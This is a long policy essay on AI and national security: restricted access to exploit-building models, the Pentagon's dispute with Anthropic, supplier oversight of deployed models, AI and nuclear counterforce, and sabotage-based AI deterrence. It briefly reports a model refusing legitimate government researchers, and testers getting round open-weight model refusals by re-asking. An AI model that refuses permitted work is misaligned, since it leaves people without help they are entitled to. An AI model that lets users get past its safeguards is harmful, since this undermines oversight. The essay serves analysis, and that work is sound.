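The main objection to these programmes is that they give defenders the same skill that attackers need. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that runs on billions of devices, and built an attack that would let someone set up a convincing fake bank website. A working attack is useful to defenders because it proves that the flaw is real and serious. Anthropic could not easily have removed the ability to build one without making the model worse at defence, so it could only choose who got the model.

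A patch can help attackers too, because it shows them where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is exposed. AI is becoming very good at turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests this skill. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it tested Astra again on 20 newer flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

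Google had been a Glasswing partner since April. It may not have searched the same code with Mythos, but Astra's discoveries suggest that searching important software once isn't enough to make it safe. A better model may find flaws that an earlier one missed, so denial would require constant work, much as cyber persistence theory predicts.

Defenders still have some advantages, because they can read and change their own source code and search a program for flaws before releasing it. For this reason, Anthropic expects AI to eventually make software much harder to attack. The difficult period comes first, while attackers can find flaws in old software faster than its owners can fix them.

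### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic expects other companies to build models as capable as Mythos soon. It started Glasswing to make use of a lead it knew would be temporary, so the case for restricted access depends on how much defenders can repair before those models arrive.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step job that AISI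 thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

A lead of four to seven months doesn't leave defenders much time. If maintainers take the full 90 days to fix a flaw, users have about one month left to install the repair with a four-month lead, and about four months with a seven-month lead. Some users will take much longer, as the continued downloads of software with the Log4Shell flaw showed.

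The new attackers would also pay less. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The lag may be longer for the hardest work. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump it saw in Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. But these tests cover only publicly available models. A rival government might secretly have a better model or steal the weights of an American one. Even among companies, Anthropic's lead was short, because AISI saw a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month.

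Restricted access therefore seems useful, particularly for companies that can repair their own products quickly. It is much less convincing as a lasting deterrent, because defenders will have to search for flaws again with every new generation of models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments have had much more freedom than ordinary customers. In January 2026, the US military's terms for using Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US defence department. The judge, Rita Lin, also cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos around April. The agency spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a model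 that Anthropic restricted to help defenders may also have gone to an attacker.

The lawsuit concerns two uses that Anthropic would not allow. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

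In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government may legally buy records that AI could assemble into a detailed picture of any American's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought AI was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

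The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used its model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company had expected officers to call it in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, arguing that military planners face too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

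The worry about emergencies is reasonable, but Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The Pentagon could also have accepted two bans that, by its own account, would not have hindered it. Its refusal suggests that a government may resist limits even when *g* is small, because it dislikes being bound. It might be more willing to accept a limit that it negotiated with another government and that also restrained a rival.

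On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each declaration in a different court.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and found the declaration under the first law invalid. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority saw no link with Anthropic's speech and thought the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed. In an April order,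 reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the same court had similarly said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the declaration.

Much of the disagreement was about the wording of the two laws. The first covers sabotage by an adversary, whereas the majority of the court in Washington read the second as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

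The case is still open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, shows that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the second law. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

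Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that suppliers probably could not confine a government's AI to deterrence. Anthropic took a bigger risk than its competitors to keep its limits, yet those limits still let the Pentagon use Claude for spying, hacking and planning operations. The Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the alternatives had raised such concerns.

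A company with a much better model might have more bargaining power. The government kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic after declaring the company a risk, which suggests that officials did not find it easy to replace. But this advantage would last only until a more accommodating competitor caught up.

### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier's power to enforce its rules depends on whether the model runs on the supplier's computers, on a customer's closed network, or on the computers of anyone who has downloaded the weights.

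| | Supplier's computers | Customer's closed network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the supplier see requests?** | Yes, if its contracts and privacy rules allow | Usually not | No |
| **Can it block a request?** | Yes | Only by training the model to refuse before delivery | Only by training that users can undo |
| **Can it withdraw the model?** | Yes | Not by itself, though it can withhold the next one | No |
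| **What else can it do?** | Close the account | End the contract or sue | Sue, if it can find the user |

Even a supplier that runs the service may not know what a customer is doing. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated through its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, because it had promised not to read customers' data. It found support for parts of the report and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

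Microsoft showed that a supplier can enforce its terms against a foreign military, but it acted only after journalists had identified the violation. *The Guardian* also reported that the Israeli military unit involved had moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Other parts of the Israeli military remained Microsoft customers. The unit lost a convenient supplier, but there is no sign that it had to give up the surveillance.

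AI companies that host their own models can monitor use more closely than Microsoft did, as OpenAI does to detect cyber abuse. But rules for users do not constrain an AI system that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI monitors for that danger separately.

A supplier sees much less of how its model is used on a closed network. The Pentagon justified its action against Anthropic partly by claiming that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could do neither. Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, it can't see what officials ask or change how the model answers. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance,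 Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press or a whistleblower, much as Microsoft did.

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, and this is the only limit that stays with the model on a closed network, where the supplier can't see how it is used. But a majority of the appeals court in Washington counted this against Anthropic, holding that the way the company trained Claude could constrain military operations even though Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. As evidence, the majority cited an incident in which Claude had refused to answer government researchers. According to Judge Lin, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since dealt with the problem. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the Pentagon will have more reason to treat a supplier as a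 risk when the supplier's limits work more reliably.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses almost all control over how the model is used. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often remove its safeguards easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. CAISI, the American centre that helped test Kimi K3, warns that people who run open-weight models on their own computers can get round the safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks.

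In an early case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it could not take back the weights the researchers already had. The research paper doesn't show that Chinese forces ever used the tool. The American military was probably the only one that would have obeyed Meta's ban on military use, but a few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

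## How AI built for ordinary purposes could weaken nuclear deterrence

AI companies' rules mostly forbid particular acts, such as mass surveillance or breaking into someone else's network. A firm that uses AI to count trucks in satellite pictures breaks none of these rules. But China and Russia carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, and software that finds trucks well may help a rival find those too. A state could therefore threaten another's nuclear deterrent without building a new weapon if it got better at reading satellite pictures, listening to the ocean, breaking into networks and tracking fast objects.

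### What a second strike depends on

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces. If it succeeded completely, the victim would lose its deterrent.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who spoke to 80,000 Hours alongside Winter-Levy, described three ways to prevent a second strike. An attacker can destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Combining these methods can help, because missile defences have less to stop if few missiles are left.

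Strategic stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that war can still happen under strategic stability, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. The pressure to strike first comes from vulnerability, since a government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to fire them before then.

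### Six requirements for a disarming strike

In June 2026 Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, listed what an attacker would have to do:

1. Stop the victim from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles while the attack is still on its way.
2. Find every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
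4. Destroy every missile silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Shoot down the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo.

Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept attackers from meeting these requirements. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a rival can add missiles for far less than it costs to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defence has the cost advantage. He thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mainly by doing the work of engineers.

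A tenfold saving is hard to derive from Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and office work made up between half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove 70 to 80 percent of the remaining costs, which include materials and technicians' wages. Pimpale replies that parts would get cheaper too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its hardware may cost only a few thousand.

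The rival's costs would also have to stay high for years, because building thousands of satellites and interceptors takes that long. If the rival's AI is only months behind, its engineering will become cheaper long before the leader has finished building. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the leader's advantage in AI is both large and lasting.

### Ten submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, so a country that attacks and misses a single submarine may lose its largest cities.

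Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker finds and destroys each one independently with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten are lost is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If the probability rises to 0.99, the chance of losing all ten is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A small improvement in the chance of destroying each submarine means an attack that would probably have failed to destroy them all will now probably succeed. Even then, at least one submarine escapes about one time in ten. If the attacker also has to destroy a hundred mobile launchers, and has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, its chance of destroying everything drops to about a third.

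But the submarines' fates may not be independent. Boats of the same class share the same pumps and propellers, so a new sensor might work against all of them or none. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of having such a sensor would have a 90 percent chance of sinking all ten submarines, compared with 35 percent if the sinkings were independent, even though each submarine's risk is 90 percent in both cases. Dependence can also favour the defender. If the attacker has nine vessels to follow ten submarines, each submarine again has a 90 percent chance of being sunk, but one always survives. The first sinking may also warn the other crews.

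If the chance of losing each one is 90 percent, the chance of losing all ten could be anything from zero to 90 percent. If it is 99 percent, the chance of losing all ten must lie between 90 and 99 percent, so it hardly matters whether the losses are correlated. An attacker would want to be sure it had reached 99 percent, but it could not test this because, as Winter-Levy points out, nobody can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine.

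### Sound, noise and false alarms

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it. Shipping is also making the background noisier while submarines get quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones, but Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software may not be enough. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of judgements an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. A network that makes a million judgements an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can reduce false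 alarms by making the network less sensitive, but then it misses more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off up to a point, but it cannot recover information that never reached the sensors.

Submarines also move into areas that the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of finding a moving target is

1 − e⁻ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of times the searcher could have swept the whole area. One full sweep gives a 63 percent chance and three give 95 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes about 4.6 sweeps, even if the crew makes no effort to evade and the sensor never errs. The searcher must then keep following each submarine it finds until it has found the rest.

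Pimpale expects satellites to help find submarines by spotting their wakes on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are much more doubtful. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might see if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres, as one in hiding might, makes no detectable waves. Pimpale also suggests satellites that shine lasers into the sea, and says some frequencies can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. NASA's ICESat-2 satellite, which measures depth with a laser, has reached only about 40 metres in very clear water.

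New sensors can also protect submarines. China and Russia keep theirs fairly close to home, where shore-based aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can threaten American submarines hunting them. The number of American attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick argues that sensors are easier to install and maintain near a country's own coast than across a distant ocean, and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

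His forecast assumes that the major powers' technology improves roughly in parallel, and a large AI lead would upset that assumption. America's past success in tracking Soviet submarines shows that a temporary advantage at sea is possible, but finding many submarines is far from finding all of them at once.

### Missile trucks and silos

Mobile launchers are easier to find because radar works on land and, unlike ordinary cameras, also works at night and through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a camera in orbit could have seen all four at once in less than 1 percent of hours.

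Individual radar satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a military network for tracking missile launchers in which each additional satellite would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, and its customers include insurers who want to map floods. Each covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the military satellites would have covered, so matching one would cost $500 million to $1 billion, at best half the old price before adjusting for inflation. The bigger change is that commercial customers now pay for some of the satellites.

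AI could search satellite pictures for mobile launchers faster than human analysts can. An attacker with enough warheads doesn't need a launcher's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres if roads run in every direction. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, which cuts the area to about 310 square kilometres. Firing from close range therefore helps the attacker as much as good software does, unless the attacker can redirect missiles in flight.

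The defender can respond cheaply by driving launchers faster, hanging nets over roads and building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked just like a common articulated lorry. An observer with perfect images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries, but might have found it by tracking where each lorry spent the night. A country with little territory and few launchers has less scope for such measures, so North Korea is more vulnerable than Russia.

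AI matters least for silos, because attackers already know where they are. What counts is accuracy. If a warhead destroys a silo within a distance *r*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *m* of their target, the chance of destroying the silo with one reliable warhead is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*m*)²).

When *r* and *m* are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Halving the miss distance raises it to 94 percent. An attacker who halves the miss distance could instead keep the chance at 50 percent and use a warhead about one-eighth as powerful, because the destructive radius grows with the cube root of the explosive power.

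Pimpale thinks that smaller warheads would also weaken the nuclear taboo. Citing work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on the accuracy of modern missiles, he estimates that a counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Much of that accuracy predates today's AI, and a leader would have to trust the estimate while firing at hundreds of silos. Lower expected casualties might make a leader more willing to order the strike, but some enemy missiles could still survive it.

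### Warning, command and missile defence

A country that sees an attack coming can fire its silo missiles before they are hit, so the attacker needs to blind or confuse it. Pimpale doubts that hackers could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI that finds software flaws could help delay warnings or make officials distrust them. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command.

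*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed. Isolating a system helps but does not fully protect it. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection.

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. An attacker would have to disable enough of them at once, using software it had tested only on a model of the real network. Hackers who spent months inside the network preparing might be discovered, and the victim could mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell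 them to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed.

Missile defence relies on software that tracks many fast objects and predicts their paths, which also helps avoid collisions in orbit. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data on enemy decoys, and rivals can hide that data or stage misleading tests. A large attack would also be hard to stop completely. If 100 missiles survive the first strike and the defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, about five get through, and the chance of stopping them all is about 0.6 percent. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale proposes putting tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in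 orbit. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid any such defence by travelling underwater.

### How AI helps the side that hides

So far in this account, AI has mostly helped the finder, but Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that it may help the hider more. Lonergan summarises his view as being that AI could improve military deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) had already argued for "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically. Such a program could move decoys, schedule real movements during gaps in satellite coverage and fill the airwaves with false radio traffic.

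The idea reappears in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few excellent ones. They also expect armies to keep letting local units decide how to carry out their orders, because those units know things that headquarters doesn't. AI could help cyber defenders by writing software with fewer flaws. In the contest between hiding and finding, they doubt that better sensors and faster analysis will eliminate battlefield uncertainty.

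One of its reasons is that combining data from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because finders don't need a perfect solution to every case, and programmers often get good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. A better reason is that AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, however intelligent it is. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so the report does not independently confirm his view.

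Another RAND report found that simple tricks, such as nets and plywood decoys, are often cheaper and work better than adversarial attacks, which alter an object's appearance in ways calculated to fool image-recognition software. Adversarial attacks are hard to carry out in the real world, and combining several kinds of sensor makes them harder still. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are already learning to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

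A country hiding its nuclear weapons can also save its best tricks for a war. Fetter and Sankaran note that its rival's software will then have no chance to learn them before the nuclear exchange. The case that hiding will keep working is strong for submarines, because of the physics of seawater and because the rival needs near-perfect success. It is less certain for trucks, which have to use roads and bases that a rival can watch for years.

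### When fear is enough

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no country ever gains the ability to disarm a rival. RAND warned in a 2018 report, quoted by Government Executive (2018), that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security". Governments can't see how well a rival's software works, and the rival can't easily prove that it works badly.

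Some responses to this fear are fairly safe, such as sending more submarines to sea or building decoys. But a frightened government might take riskier steps, such as preparing to launch on warning or letting local commanders fire without orders. Goldstein and Salib add that it might build a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. These measures make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental war more likely. The government could also build more weapons, and according to Kimball, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

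A government with little time to decide may also rely more on AI to interpret warnings. In November 1979 someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then displayed a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the data to realise that the attack was false. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second strike have less reason to take such risks with AI. A state that makes a rival feel vulnerable may therefore push it towards the kind of automation most likely to start a war by mistake.

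### Keeping the tools and giving up the strike

A state could give up counterforce and lose almost none of AI's economic value, since farmers and insurers don't need to locate China's mobile missile launchers. It would lose more militarily, because the satellites that find nuclear launchers also find conventional ones, and navies hunt submarines mainly to protect their own ships. A government would be reluctant to give up either capability.

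| Tool | Ordinary use | Counterforce use | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image analysis | Mapping floods, counting lorries | Following missile trucks | The satellites, but not what the software looks for |
| Ocean sensing | Climate research, protecting one's own submarines | Following a rival's submarines | Some ships, drones and sensors, especially near the rival's bases |
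| Network intrusion | Testing one's own systems | Disrupting nuclear command | Nothing, unless the victim finds the intruder |
| Missile tracking | Avoiding collisions in orbit, warning of attack | Guiding interceptors | Radars, satellites and large numbers of interceptors |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that nobody could verify a limit on counterforce software, even with intrusive inspections, because inspectors would have to see the code actually running and the owner could disguise its purpose. The American and Chinese leaders' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons doesn't cover this software, since a human could still order a strike that AI had made possible.

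The equipment an attacker needs is easier to monitor than the software. It would still need vessels to follow submarines, missiles close enough to arrive within minutes, and thousands of interceptors if it wanted to stop the missiles that survived its strike. States could agree to keep underwater drones out of the waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol, or to limit interceptors in orbit, without restricting image analysis. Pimpale also suggests limits on satellites and interceptors, but doubts that the leading state would accept a treaty that benefits only its rival. The leader would have some reason to accept, because a rival that feels safe is less likely to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

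Nuclear command networks are the most difficult case. Nuclear states would gain from a mutual promise to stay out of each other's networks, but each also wants to know whether the other is preparing to attack. An intrusion meant only to gather intelligence may look exactly like one meant to block a launch order.

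## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that fears what a rival's AI could do to its nuclear forces can hide those forces better or try to stop the rival from building the AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on the second option, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that expects this will not make the bid.

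The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing differs. A state retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project is finished, because afterwards the rival may be too strong to punish. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares the threat of sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

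The argument has six steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals will see the project coming.
3. They can tell when it has gone too far.
4. They can sabotage it.
5. They can do so without starting a war that costs them more than the sabotage saves.
6. The leading state knows all this and holds back.

### The ladder and the safeguards

Sabotage would start small. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the proposed escalation ladder. It runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the leading state another chance to back down. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds grimmer possibilities, such as hiring local criminals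 to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating leading researchers, or exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the United States. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the system stable. Governments would tell each other in advance what would make them escalate. They would build large data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and open them to inspection. They would also learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that serve consumers. Most unusually, they would avoid protecting their own projects too well. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

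### Competition below the line

MAIM would not confine AI to deterrence, because a state could still use AI for trade, research, espionage and war planning as long as it didn't try to leave its rivals helpless. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The others are staying competitive in AI and keeping dangerous AI from spreading, so under the proposal, states would still compete hard.

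The threatened sabotage need not involve AI, since a missile or bolt cutters might be enough. MAIM is still a useful test of whether AI can be confined to deterrence because, like such confinement, it requires states to set limits on a technology they use for almost everything and detect when a rival exceeds them.

### A prize worth attacking for

States would have a motive to sabotage a rival's AI project if they feared it would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists to invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps to escape nuclear deterrence altogether. They doubt that promises of peaceful use would help, because an American promise would not reassure Russia much.

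*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why the race might be less stable than a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to launch, disarms the enemy with probability *q*, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs *D*. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *q*) × *D*) / *q*.

If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *q* is 10 percent, the prize must exceed 9,100. If the enemy could not retaliate, the prize would only have to exceed 100. The model assumes that the winner of a race to AGI dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate.

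The political scientist James Fearon rejects that assumption in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade or easily coerce a state whose nuclear forces were properly arranged, because the victim could respond to any serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. He also expects long delays between an AI's ideas and working weapons, because engineering, production and training take time. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will offer total dominance.

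Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on the article that a lead measured in months can hide a growing gap in capability. For example, if some measure of AI capability doubles every year, a country six months behind has about 71 percent of the leader's capability. If AI starts to speed up its own development and the measure doubles every two months, a country six months behind has only 12.5 percent.

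This reply explains how a small lead could become a large one, but it doesn't show that even a very large lead would neutralise a nuclear arsenal. The difficulty of finding every missile submarine at once suggests that Fearon is right for at least the next several years. But a government may attack because of what it believes, even if it is wrong. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. He adds that, instead of trying to stop an American project, China might prefer to let the Americans go first, spy on them and then put the technology to use faster than they do. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance, approximately, that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered.

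### Seeing the project in time

A rival can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model developed with much less computing infrastructure than American companies used. Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond, and that intelligence agencies would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories.

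A country monitoring a rival's AI project could make two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had won. Arnold thinks fear of the second mistake could push each side to strike early, especially if each suspects that the other thinks the same way.

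Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories guard their secrets badly. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. This is a good answer to the worry about finding the site. DeepSeek's success is only a partial counterexample, because catching up cheaply is easier than pulling far ahead unseen. The answer is weaker on finding out what goes on inside, because satellites can't see that. Spies would have to find out, and the leading state would have strong reasons to stop them.

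### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose as their main red line an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival country were designing its own successors.

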